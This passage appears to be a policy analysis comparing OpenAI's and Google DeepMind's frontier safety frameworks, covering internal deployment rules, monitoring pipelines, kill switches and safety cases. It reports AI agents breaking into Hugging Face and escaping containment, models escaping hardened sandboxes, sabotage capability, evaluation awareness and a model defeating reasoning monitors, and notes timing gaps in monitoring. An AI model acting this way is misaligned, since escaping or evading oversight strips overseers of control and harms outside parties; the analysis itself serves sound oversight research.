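The gap between the two levels is particularly wide for self-improvement. At High, the framework lists only security controls. OpenAI explains that reaching this level suggests self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate", and that by then it needs to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical, so High is mainly an early warning. The security standard includes some controls that could restrict an AI agent, such as giving each account only the access it needs and requiring several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure.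 But much of it concerns employees, their devices and outside attackers. As with Anthropic's 2025 policy, the requirement does more to stop someone from stealing the model than to stop the model from sabotaging research it has permission to work on.

Affordances partly determine when OpenAI must assess a model. The framework covers significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. It also covers an existing model if OpenAI changes its deployment so much that the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies. OpenAI's examples are releasing the weights, allowing customers to fine-tune the model, and adding significant new features. Giving an internal agent new credentials could arguably qualify too, but OpenAI does not mention this. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders that oversees the framework, decides unclear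 cases.

### The clause on internal use

OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" of a model that reaches High cybersecurity capability. Such a model removes existing bottlenecks to cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The High entries for biology and self-improvement contain no such requirement. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, says in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that cyber is the only category that triggers these safeguards.

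OpenAI put the clause there because a model skilled at hacking could get past the monitoring and sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a program can reach) that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk. In the terms used earlier, hacking skill increases a model's reachable capabilities by letting it gain access that nobody granted. This is a sensible reason to include cyber, but it does not justify leaving out self-improvement, because an agent with permission to edit training code can sabotage it without hacking anything.

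The framework's entry on "long-range autonomy" also contains a broader rule. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions that is enough to realise a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. It is a "research category", meaning OpenAI studies it and tries to develop ways to measure it, but has not set a High or Critical threshold. In 2025, OpenAI judged the threat models too immature for full tracking.

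OpenAI lists a "potential response" to long-range autonomy, which is to require a safeguards report on misalignment if a model is High or Critical in *any* tracked category. A model with long-range autonomy that was rated High in self-improvement would then need this report even if it was poor at hacking. Stein-Perlman's reading is right for the table of tracked categories, but this entry may extend the requirement. The word "potential" makes it hard to tell whether OpenAI had committed to that.

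A safeguards report sets out how a given deployment could lead to severe harm, what would prevent it and how much risk remains. For a misaligned model, OpenAI can rely on one or more of five claims, provided that together they address every plausible route to the harm:

- the model cannot carry out the harmful task autonomously
- it applies human values consistently, even in new situations
- it reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm
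- human and AI oversight would detect and stop harmful actions
- the system's design denies it the access or persistence it would need

The last claim is directly about affordances. OpenAI's examples of ways to support it include limiting the model's access to the internet, credentials and files, and its ability to keep information between sessions. The capability threshold triggers the report, but the deployment affects what OpenAI has to show. For the coding model described earlier, OpenAI might be able to rely on restricted access in the chat window. That would be harder for the agent with cluster credentials, and OpenAI would probably need evidence about the model's alignment or the quality of its oversight.

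OpenAI does not say how much internal use is "large-scale" or how strong the evidence must be. When it announced version 2 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Stein-Perlman welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal deployment, which he considered much better than the single sentence on alignment in the 2023 version. But he objected that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This seems fair. OpenAI says it will choose a method and a pass mark for each safeguard, but it will set the pass marks case by case and offers its list of possible safeguards only as examples.

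### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The clause had its first test on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The model had passed all three of OpenAI's cyber benchmarks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but could not rule this out.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released the model without the required safeguards against misalignment, and accused it of breaking California's AI safety law. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misinterpreted the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The company had already written in the system card that the safeguards were needed only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and had promised to make this clearer in future versions.

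The 2025 text gives some support to both readings. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the entry for High cyber capability, where OpenAI describes the risk that a model could bypass its technical safeguards, but the entry's list of required safeguards has no such condition. The Midas Project relies on the requirement as written, while OpenAI relies on the explanation of why the requirement exists.

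OpenAI's reading is harder to apply because it depends on long-range autonomy, which OpenAI could not measure well. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or threshold for this ability and was relying on proxies such as TerminalBench, a public benchmark. It wrote that it did not yet have evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex possessed the necessary autonomy. It had been more cautious about cyber capability, treating the model as High because it could not rule out that level. If OpenAI had applied the same standard to autonomy, it would have had difficulty avoiding the safeguards.

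The system card contains some evidence of autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the cyber tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. This does not establish long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it, since the model failed the hardest tests of evading defences. It also failed every challenge in an outside company's test of multi-stage attacks. Because the evidence was mixed, it matters who has the burden of proof.

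The framework already had a way to deal with this uncertainty. One of the five claims OpenAI can make in a safeguards report is that the model lacks autonomous capability, which it supports with a test of long-range autonomy. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI had to produce this evidence, or support another of the claims, before using the model internally on a large scale. Under OpenAI's reading, the model was exempt until there was evidence that it was autonomous enough.

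This made a practical difference because OpenAI conceded that its monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a safeguards report on internal deployment. OpenAI had begun monitoring its internally deployed models about five months before the release, and by then the system covered all internal Codex use through standard software, but it reviewed the activity after the fact. OpenAI did take the results as a sign that the model had a low propensity for misalignment. Apollo Research, which tested a nearly final version, also found little covert deception. In the same tests, however, the model was highly capable of sabotaging AI research when instructed to, scoring an average of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2.

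*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critical post from July 2026, lists the episode under "evading the rules". The evidence does not show whether OpenAI changed its interpretation to suit the release or, as it maintains, only then noticed that its wording was unclear. Either way, OpenAI decided by itself what the clause meant, in the same document that announced the first model the clause might have applied to.

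OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught, and the company paused access to it. After OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might already have crossed its own red lines. The magazine noted that critics had questioned in February whether OpenAI was complying with the same safeguards.

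The attack weakens the argument that long-range autonomy was still out of reach, and makes it harder for OpenAI to point to an absence of evidence, as it did in February. OpenAI's definition gives a cyberattack without human direction as its example. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI described the attack as evidence that highly capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". This does not prove that OpenAI broke its rule. The agents were taking part in a test, which may not count as large-scale internal deployment, and a High-level threat is supposed to involve severe harm.

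### Monitoring by model and by tools

On 18 August, OpenAI announced new rules that depend on both the model and its affordances. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and on frontier training runs that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI considered these the riskiest uses because they could combine advanced capabilities with tools, sensitive systems and network access. It had not monitored every training run or other use in which a model had tools.

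The new rules use two OpenAI models as reference points, the earlier Sol and the more capable Astra. OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. "Inference" means running a model to produce output.

| Model | Reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools | Other inference with tools | Use without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below Sol | No new requirement | No new requirement | No new requirement |
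| Sol's level or higher, except Astra | Monitoring required | No new requirement | No new requirement |
| Astra | Monitoring required | Monitoring required | No new requirement |

The new monitoring applies only when a model has both enough capability and enough access, so it isn't required for Astra when it can only write text, or for a model weaker than Sol even with tools. For models at Sol's level, the rule covers training and evaluation but not everyday use. The older monitoring of internal coding agents covered some of that everyday use.

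If the coding model were Astra, the new rule would apply to the agent on the cluster but not to the chat window. That fits the difference in what each could do. But the rule depends only on whether the model has tools, so an agent with a calculator would need the same monitoring as one that can start training jobs, unless OpenAI makes further distinctions it has not described.

OpenAI's security rules from the same announcement are more specific about access. Any workload that runs code written by a model needs stronger isolation, and OpenAI has added controls to keep higher-risk workloads off the internet. The strictest protections apply to Astra, to models specialised in cybersecurity, and to all other cyber-related work. In the last case, the task triggers the protection, even if the model is weaker. OpenAI kept many Astra workloads paused until it could move them to environments that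 met the new standard.

The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. When they find something suspicious, they pass it to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces a concern. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An hour could therefore pass before anyone stops the model, which is faster than a later review of the logs but still gives an agent time to do a lot.

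OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though the figure varies substantially between workloads. If a training run used 1,000 hours of chip time to generate the model's output, monitoring that output would take about 200 more. The extra compute gives OpenAI a reason to concentrate monitoring where a model has both the skill and the means to do damage, although OpenAI does not say that it limited the rules to save money.

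OpenAI's monitoring has expanded since then. In October, Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that OpenAI was monitoring all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as internal Codex use.

### Research, internal deployment and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) describes how the company's protections change as a model moves from research to internal deployment and then to external deployment. At each stage, the company judges the protections against the model's "capabilities and access". It uses four kinds of protection: training the model to be aligned, sandboxing it, blocking harmful actions, and monitoring what it does.

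During research, OpenAI relies most on containment. One reason, given in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, is that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. OpenAI therefore cannot assume that they will behave well if they get out. It now trains and evaluates frontier models behind several layers of isolation, with no connection to the live internet. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack these barriers, and they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines and reach the internet, which gives OpenAI good reason not to depend on containment alone.

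OpenAI added another control in November. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Each job gets an ID, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitoring system decides to stop a job, Control Room marks its ID as terminated and refuses any further requests. The model stops producing output within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving the instruction, not counting the time it takes to notice the problem. If Control Room fails, it denies all requests. OpenAI built the control into the software that runs the models because researchers frequently change the code for individual jobs.

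Every research job that runs a model as an agent must also have an approved safety case. As Raj describes the rule, it depends on how OpenAI uses the model, not on which capability threshold the model has reached.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the November post, staff can give a model deployed internally more access to the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code repositories and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledges that this increases the risk. It then relies more on the model's alignment, system-level safeguards and real-time monitoring, particularly for attempts to get around security restrictions or send out confidential data.

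Staff need to grant some of this access for the model to be useful, but doing so loosens the containment just as the model gains access to valuable systems. The other protections have to make up for this, and alignment is harder to test than a sandbox because it concerns what the model tends to do. The long-running model that OpenAI paused in July had failed in ways its earlier evaluations missed.

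In external deployment, OpenAI focuses on preventing both misuse and misalignment at scale. It doesn't know most of the users, so safeguards that block harmful requests are more important than in internal use. For the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, it trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests, monitored conversations in real time, and required users who often did high-risk cyber work to verify their identity.

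These stages come in a different order from those in the 2025 framework, where most of the specific safeguards for a High model had to be in place before external release. OpenAI now describes substantial protections for models that no customer has used. It also recognises that the right protection depends on what a model can access, a factor the self-improvement thresholds leave out.

### How binding are the new practices?

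Most of these practices are outside the Preparedness Framework. In August OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to bring its new safeguards together, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised version by mid-November, so the April 2025 text remains in force.

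OpenAI was supposed to change that text sooner, having written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI explained that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". The Critical cybersecurity threshold, like OpenAI's highest biological threshold, applies whether or not a given deployment provides those tools.

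Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, when it thought Astra might be Critical, it paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, but other Astra training and evaluations continued under the new security rules. It then described the safeguards for Critical capabilities in the September announcement. OpenAI could argue that this was enough, since the framework does not say where it must specify the safeguards. But outsiders have to piece together the rules for its most dangerous models from a series of posts.

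The safety cases have a similar problem, because they are not necessarily as rigorous as their name suggests. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called matching the rigour of safety cases in other safety-critical industries an "aspirational north star", described its proposals as initial guidelines, and said it was working on a framework to codify them. Six weeks later, Control Room required an approved safety case for every agentic research job. That requirement may still be strict in practice, because the system can refuse to run a job that lacks authorisation.

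Even the framework's rules leave OpenAI considerable freedom. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation. A board committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It may do so only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change, and its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's.

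The framework is also separate from the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI has designated for compliance with California's AI law. But a voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If the state wins on this point, OpenAI could be liable for misleading the public about its internal safeguards, even where no law required those safeguards.

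## How does Google DeepMind separate a model's capability level from the risk of a deployment?

Google DeepMind first checks whether a model has reached any dangerous capability level. If it has, the company assesses the risk of deploying it, which depends on the safeguards, the scale of use and the model's propensities. For AI research capabilities, this assessment covers some uses inside Google as well as external releases. A model that has reached none of the levels needs no such assessment, however much access Google gives it.

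### From capability level to decision

Google DeepMind's current rules are in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April. That version was still the newest in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026).

The framework relies mainly on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took steps to prevent it. To set a level, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause the harm, then the minimum abilities it would need to do so. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower and concern harm that is "significant but not severe".

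Google considers affordances and propensities, along with capabilities, when it decides which kinds of risk to study. It then takes each model through four steps:

1. **Inherent risk assessment:** Google tests the model against the levels to find out how dangerous it would be without safeguards.
2. **Mitigation:** If the model has reached a level, Google protects its weights and develops safeguards for its deployment, such as monitoring.
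3. **Residual risk assessment:** Google estimates the risk that remains with those safeguards in place. For a critical level, it adds a safety case.
4. **Acceptance:** An internal body, which Google calls "the appropriate governance function", decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

During testing, Google tries to give the model suitable supporting software and enough computing power to match the systems that people are likely to build with it. The capability tests therefore assume some affordances. Google also sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level. When a model reaches this threshold, Google examines the model more closely and makes a response plan, to prepare before a later model reaches the critical level.

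Google requires the full assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model. A later version needs another one only if its capabilities have materially increased and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Giving an existing model new permissions does not trigger a new capability assessment. OpenAI, by contrast, reassesses a model if its deployment changes enough.

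Google may skip the capability assessment for a small release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if it judges that the release would be acceptably safe even if the model had reached a critical capability level. The limits on the deployment then take the place of evidence about capability. Google has no matching rule for deployments that give a model so much access that the usual capability evidence may not be enough.

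### Two critical levels for AI research

Google has two critical levels for AI research, which it calls "machine learning R&D". It bases its recommended security on a scale that RAND, a research organisation, developed for protecting model weights.

| | Acceleration level 1 | Automation level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| What meets it | The model "has been used to accelerate AI development", and AI progress is substantially faster than historical rates as a result | The model can fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost |
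| Recommended security | Level 3, which may include measures to stop any one person from getting access alone and to prevent data theft | Level 4, which may add isolation of the weights and stronger data-centre security |

Automation is a capability threshold, since a model can meet it before anyone has replaced a team. Its cost condition is stricter than Anthropic's, which allows a model to cost five times as much as the humans. If a research team cost $10 million a year and a model could do the same work for $30 million, the model would meet Anthropic's cost condition but not Google's. However, Anthropic's test requires the replacement of all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers. Google's "any team" could mean every team or just one, and a model could probably replace one team much earlier.

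Acceleration is an outcome threshold. Google gives no figure for "substantially" and does not specify which years count as historical, so its threshold is harder to check than Anthropic's doubling or OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. The threshold is also worded in the past tense, so a model reaches it only after people have used the model to speed up AI research, which is one of the uses Google wants to review before it begins. The alert threshold helps with this problem because Google can use expert judgement as well as test scores to anticipate the level, and may apply safeguards early "where appropriate".

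Google can also judge both levels from its own rate of progress. For misuse, it has to allow for outsiders who work harder than its testers did to draw out a dangerous ability. But it does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so its own experience is a reasonable guide to what its models can contribute to that research.

Google has also used benchmarks. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026) reports results on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems. The model averaged 1.27 on a scale adjusted to human performance, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On one problem it cut a training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. Google concluded that the average was still below the alert threshold, but the card does not give the threshold's value. RE-Bench can show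 that a model is a skilled research engineer, but it does not measure whether Google's research is moving faster.

Google recommends less security for acceleration than for automation because it expects the speed-up to come more from "systems of models integrated with workflows" than from the model alone. A thief who took only the weights would therefore gain less. This is a sensible argument about theft, but it also implies that much of such a model's power comes from how Google uses it, which better protection of the weights does not address.

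### Stealth and situational awareness

Google has one tracked level for models that might work against their operators. It combines situational awareness and stealth. Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant details of the deployment, such as how often anyone checks the model's work. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the level if it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

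Google then periodically assesses the risk from misalignment. These assessments may consider the model's propensities, its capabilities and Google's defences, and must account for high-risk internal use. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning in high-risk deployments. Google can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous propensities.

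That last option is hard to rely on. A model with strong situational awareness is better at noticing when it is being tested, so its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the safety documents for Google's newest frontier model, thezvi reports that Argon is much more aware of being evaluated than earlier models, with mixed evidence on how much this affects the results. He quotes Argon as writing that if it hijacked a compiler it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". A model that holds back for that reason might stop doing so once it believes nobody is studying it.

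The level is also vague. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a frontierrisk review by a researcher at the think tank GovAI, calls it arguably the most important tracked level to get right, but says it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it. Google had already run relevant tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro under the previous version of the framework. The model solved three situational awareness challenges almost every time, including one about the frequency of oversight, which no earlier model had done consistently. Its results on the other challenges were uneven, and Google put it below the alert threshold.

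### Which deployments need safeguards?

Once a model has reached a level, the requirements depend on both the type of risk and the type of deployment.

| Level reached | External deployment | High-risk internal deployment | Other internal use and further development |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No added requirement | No added requirement | No added requirement |
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | Acceptable residual risk and adequate security | The same | Adequate security |
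| AI research (critical) | Acceptable residual risk, a safety case, and security for the weights | The same | Security for the weights |
| Misuse, such as cyberattacks (critical) | Acceptable residual risk, a safety case, and security for the weights | Security for the weights | Security for the weights |

In its glossary, Google defines high-risk internal deployments as those restricted to its employees "for use cases with the potential to enable severe threat scenarios". Its two examples are "building internal security infrastructure or automating ML R&D".

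This makes the requirement affordance-conditioned to some extent, because whether it applies depends partly on how the model is used. Suppose the coding model from the earlier example had reached the automation level. Google would need a safety case before letting it run AI experiments on the cluster overnight, but probably not before letting an employee use it in a chat window to fix a spreadsheet script.

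Google also lists "limiting affordances" first among its possible safeguards for AI research and misalignment, followed by monitoring, auditing and alignment training. But it does not specify which controls each level of access requires. A safety case could rest on tight permissions, good monitoring, or evidence that the model is well aligned, and Google decides whether the combination is good enough.

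The residual risk assessment also considers the scope of the deployment. Google notes that small, private deployments may pose substantially less risk than large or public ones. Scope is a better guide to the risk of misuse than to the risk of sabotage. A large public release gives many people a chance to misuse a model, but a single, privately deployed agent with permission to edit the training code for the next Gemini could still do serious damage.

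Google has a specific requirement for internal use under AI research but not under cyber, while OpenAI has one under cybersecurity but not under self-improvement. Google leaves out cyber on the ground that background checks and access restrictions already deal with employees who might misuse a model, but this doesn't address what the model itself might do. A model skilled enough at hacking to escape its controls would face Google's internal deployment rules only if it had also reached the stealth level or an AI research level. It might well reach the stealth level, since getting around oversight is part of the definition of stealth.

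The framework also exempts further development from the requirement to show that residual risk is acceptable. Google defines internal deployment as a release to its employees, which seems to exclude training runs and tests. The exemption matters because a model in training may have tools and run code, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Google must still secure the weights during development, and it applies other safeguards throughout a model's life.

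### From autonomy to high-risk internal use

Google has changed its approach to autonomous models several times. The entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists autonomy as a separate domain in the 2024 framework, alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning R&D. Version 3.1 has no separate level for autonomy, but its automation and stealth levels partly cover it.

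Google DeepMind at first reviewed safety cases only for external launches. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) extended them to "large scale internal deployment" of models at the AI research capability levels. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google made this change because such models might act without direction and Google would probably build them into its AI development process.

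Version 3.1 replaced "large scale" with "high-risk". This is an improvement because the term can now cover a small deployment if the work is sensitive enough, without automatically covering a large one for harmless office tasks. Google also made the acceptance rules firmer by removing the words "for example", which introduced the conditions for accepting a model in version 3.0.

The changes to misalignment are less clearly an improvement. Version 3.0 had two exploratory critical levels for it, with no rules on acceptance. Google reused the lower level's definition, almost word for word, for the new stealth level. That level now has requirements, but Google moved it from the severe harm category to the significant harm category. The upper level covered models that might undermine human control undetected even while Google monitored their outputs, including their written reasoning. Google offered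 only further research as a safeguard and dropped the level from version 3.1. Its absence may already matter, because according to thezvi's review, Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has an incentive to, though doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

### Is a model below every level safe with any access?

Google considers a model acceptable for further development and deployment if it is below every critical level. This rests on the inability argument described earlier, that such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. If so, wider access makes no difference to that risk. Google has defined the critical levels as the minimum abilities needed for severe harm, so the conclusion follows if the levels are right and the tests are accurate. Google also applies ordinary safeguards to models below the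 levels, but the framework does not make acceptance depend on those safeguards.

Google's cyber capability tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro provide some evidence that extra resources do not always make a model more dangerous. Google compared the ordinary model with Deep Think, a mode that uses more computing power to reason. Deep Think showed no sign of greater cyber capability, even with a lot of extra computing power.

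But the argument does not fit the acceleration level, which is defined by the effect a model has had on AI research rather than by its abilities. A model might be quite capable of accelerating AI research and remain below this level because Google has not yet used it enough. The model may also fall below the automation level, since a model can greatly speed up a team's work without being able to replace the team.

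The stealth level has a different problem, which is that it assumes some oversight is in place. Google measures stealth by whether a model can get around "basic oversight mechanisms", so a model that cannot do so is safe, in this respect, where those mechanisms exist to catch it. If Google let such a model change training code overnight and nobody reviewed the changes, the model would not need stealth to do harm. The test result would still be correct, but it would no longer support the conclusion that the deployment is safe. The model would still need a reason to do harm and enough skill to do it, and Google may well review all such changes routinely. However, the framework does not require that review for a model below every level.

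The rules also distinguish models that the assessment "indicates" have reached a level from those it indicates have not, but they don't cover cases where Google cannot tell. In such cases, Anthropic in its 2025 policy and OpenAI in its cyber rating of GPT-5.3-Codex both erred on the side of caution. This matters in practice, since Google's summary for Argon, according to thezvi, "cannot rule out various thresholds".

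### Who decides what is high-risk?

Google decides which of its internal uses are high-risk, and the glossary's two examples leave much to its judgement. It is unclear, for instance, whether "automating ML R&D" includes an agent that handles part of a research project while people direct the rest.

Google's use of Argon shows how this could matter. Google announced the model on 30 September and limited outside access to trusted cybersecurity partners. Its own engineers had been using the model for daily work, including debugging, moving large codebases and designing algorithms, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*. In an early demonstration, a team of Argon agents found and applied ways to save memory across Google's data centres, freeing more than 300 tebibytes. Algorithms and data centres are both part of how Google builds its models, though neither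 use is obviously AI research or security work. These uses could count as high-risk under a strict reading of the glossary, but a more lenient reader could reasonably disagree.

Outsiders can learn little from the framework about who makes that judgement. Google writes that it has allocated responsibilities across the organisation and has procedures for escalating concerns, but the GovAI researcher points out that it does not specify who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree. Darth Sahara (2026) wrote in August, in the Russian news report *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks would transfer in September from DeepMind to the part of Google that handles public policy and government relations. The move could make them more independent of the people who build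 the models, but it also puts them in a division whose job includes looking after Google's standing with regulators.

Google does not promise to publish its decisions about internal use. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it aims to share relevant information with government authorities. Google has no equivalent of Anthropic's 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis of a riskier internal model.

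Google's model cards from earlier in 2026 do not show the internal rule being applied. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached no critical level, so the rule did not apply to it. In May, a month after version 3.1 of the framework came out, Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) used the Gemini 3.1 Pro results to conclude that the newer model was unlikely to reach any critical level. The card does not mention the tracked levels or internal deployment. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google DeepMind cited its evaluation of Gemini 3.7 Flash under the April framework.

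Argon has much fuller documentation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, is 217 pages long. It includes assessments against both critical and tracked levels, and a section on "AI control", the practice of limiting the harm a model could do even if it were misaligned. Google lists monitoring and prevention under that heading, and the framework suggests monitoring among the safeguards for high-risk internal use.

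## Why can the same model be riskier in one deployment than in another?

A model causes severe harm only if it is capable of doing so, it takes a harmful action, the action reaches something important, and the safeguards fail to stop it. The company that deploys the model largely decides what it can reach, which safeguards apply and how many tasks it performs. The same model can therefore be much riskier in one deployment than in another, even though it would get the same score on any capability test.

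### The argument for affordance-conditioned requirements

Step by step, the argument is:

1. Severe harm needs the ability to cause it, a harmful action, access to something critical, and a failure of safeguards.
2. A new deployment of the same model can change its access, its safeguards and the number of occasions on which harm could occur.
3. Models at one capability level can therefore pose very different risks, depending on how a company uses them.
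4. Safeguards should be strong enough to bring the risk of each deployment down to an acceptable level.
5. So the safeguards that a framework requires should depend on affordances as well as capability.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports the first two steps. It concludes that even for a system with the relevant abilities and propensities, the likelihood and severity of a loss of human control "depend heavily" on the deployment. It names three relevant deployment features: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do.

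A model can cause harm by accident. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions", which they expect to happen occasionally even if someone solves the alignment problem. An agent that misreads an instruction and overwrites the training data causes the same damage whatever its goals are.

The second step is a simplification, because a deployment's tools and prompts can also change what a model is able or inclined to do. This strengthens the argument that risk depends on more than the underlying model.

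Even though risk varies between deployments, a developer could apply its strictest safeguards to all of them. This would be simple and safe but expensive, as the computing cost of OpenAI's monitoring shows. A developer that wants one standard for every use will be tempted to choose one that suits ordinary use, which may be too weak for the few agents that can change the next model's training code.

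There is also a practical reason to focus on access. Researchers have a limited understanding of how capabilities and propensities lead to a loss of control, so Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues concentrate on factors outside the model that people can already change. They advise deployers to ask whether a task needs a given affordance, consider every action it would make possible, and grant only the permissions the task requires. They class AI research as a high-stakes setting, along with the military and critical infrastructure.

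### A worked example

A simple formula shows how much a deployment can matter:

*Expected undetected harmful actions a year = tasks a year × share of tasks that can reach a critical asset × chance of a harmful action in such a task × chance that the safeguards miss it*

A critical asset might be the training code for the next model. Suppose a company uses the same model both as a contained coding agent with very limited access and as a fleet of research agents. The numbers below are invented.

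| | Contained coding agent | Research fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a year | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Share that can reach a critical asset | 0.1% | 10% |
| Chance of a harmful action in such a task | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance that the safeguards miss it | 20% | 20% |
| Expected undetected harmful actions a year | 0.002 | 20 |

Of the contained agent's million tasks, 1,000 can reach a critical asset. At one harmful action per 100,000 such tasks, the company should expect 0.01 harmful actions a year. The safeguards miss a fifth of these, which leaves 0.002 undetected harmful actions a year, or one every 500 years. The fleet has 10 million tasks that can reach a critical asset, so at the same rates the company should expect 100 harmful actions a year, 20 of them undetected.

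The fleet's figure is 10,000 times as high, even though the model is the same and the safeguards are equally good. This is because the fleet performs 100 times as many tasks, and each task is 100 times as likely to involve access to something critical.

To reduce the fleet's missed harmful actions to 0.002 a year, the company would need safeguards that miss only 0.002% of them, or one in 50,000. It could also reduce the fleet's access. If only 0.1% of the fleet's tasks could reach a critical asset, there would be one harmful action a year, and safeguards that missed 0.2% would be enough. The company might reasonably accept more risk from the fleet because the research is worth more. But it should make that decision explicitly, and a threshold based only on capability would not prompt it to.

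The invented number of tasks is not unrealistically high. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. These figures cannot supply a real value for the formula, because a transcript may not correspond to one task and the figures do not show how many of the agents could reach anything critical.

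People at Anthropic read about 50 of the flagged transcripts a week. Automated monitors examine far more, so the safeguards' miss rate depends mostly on how good those monitors are.

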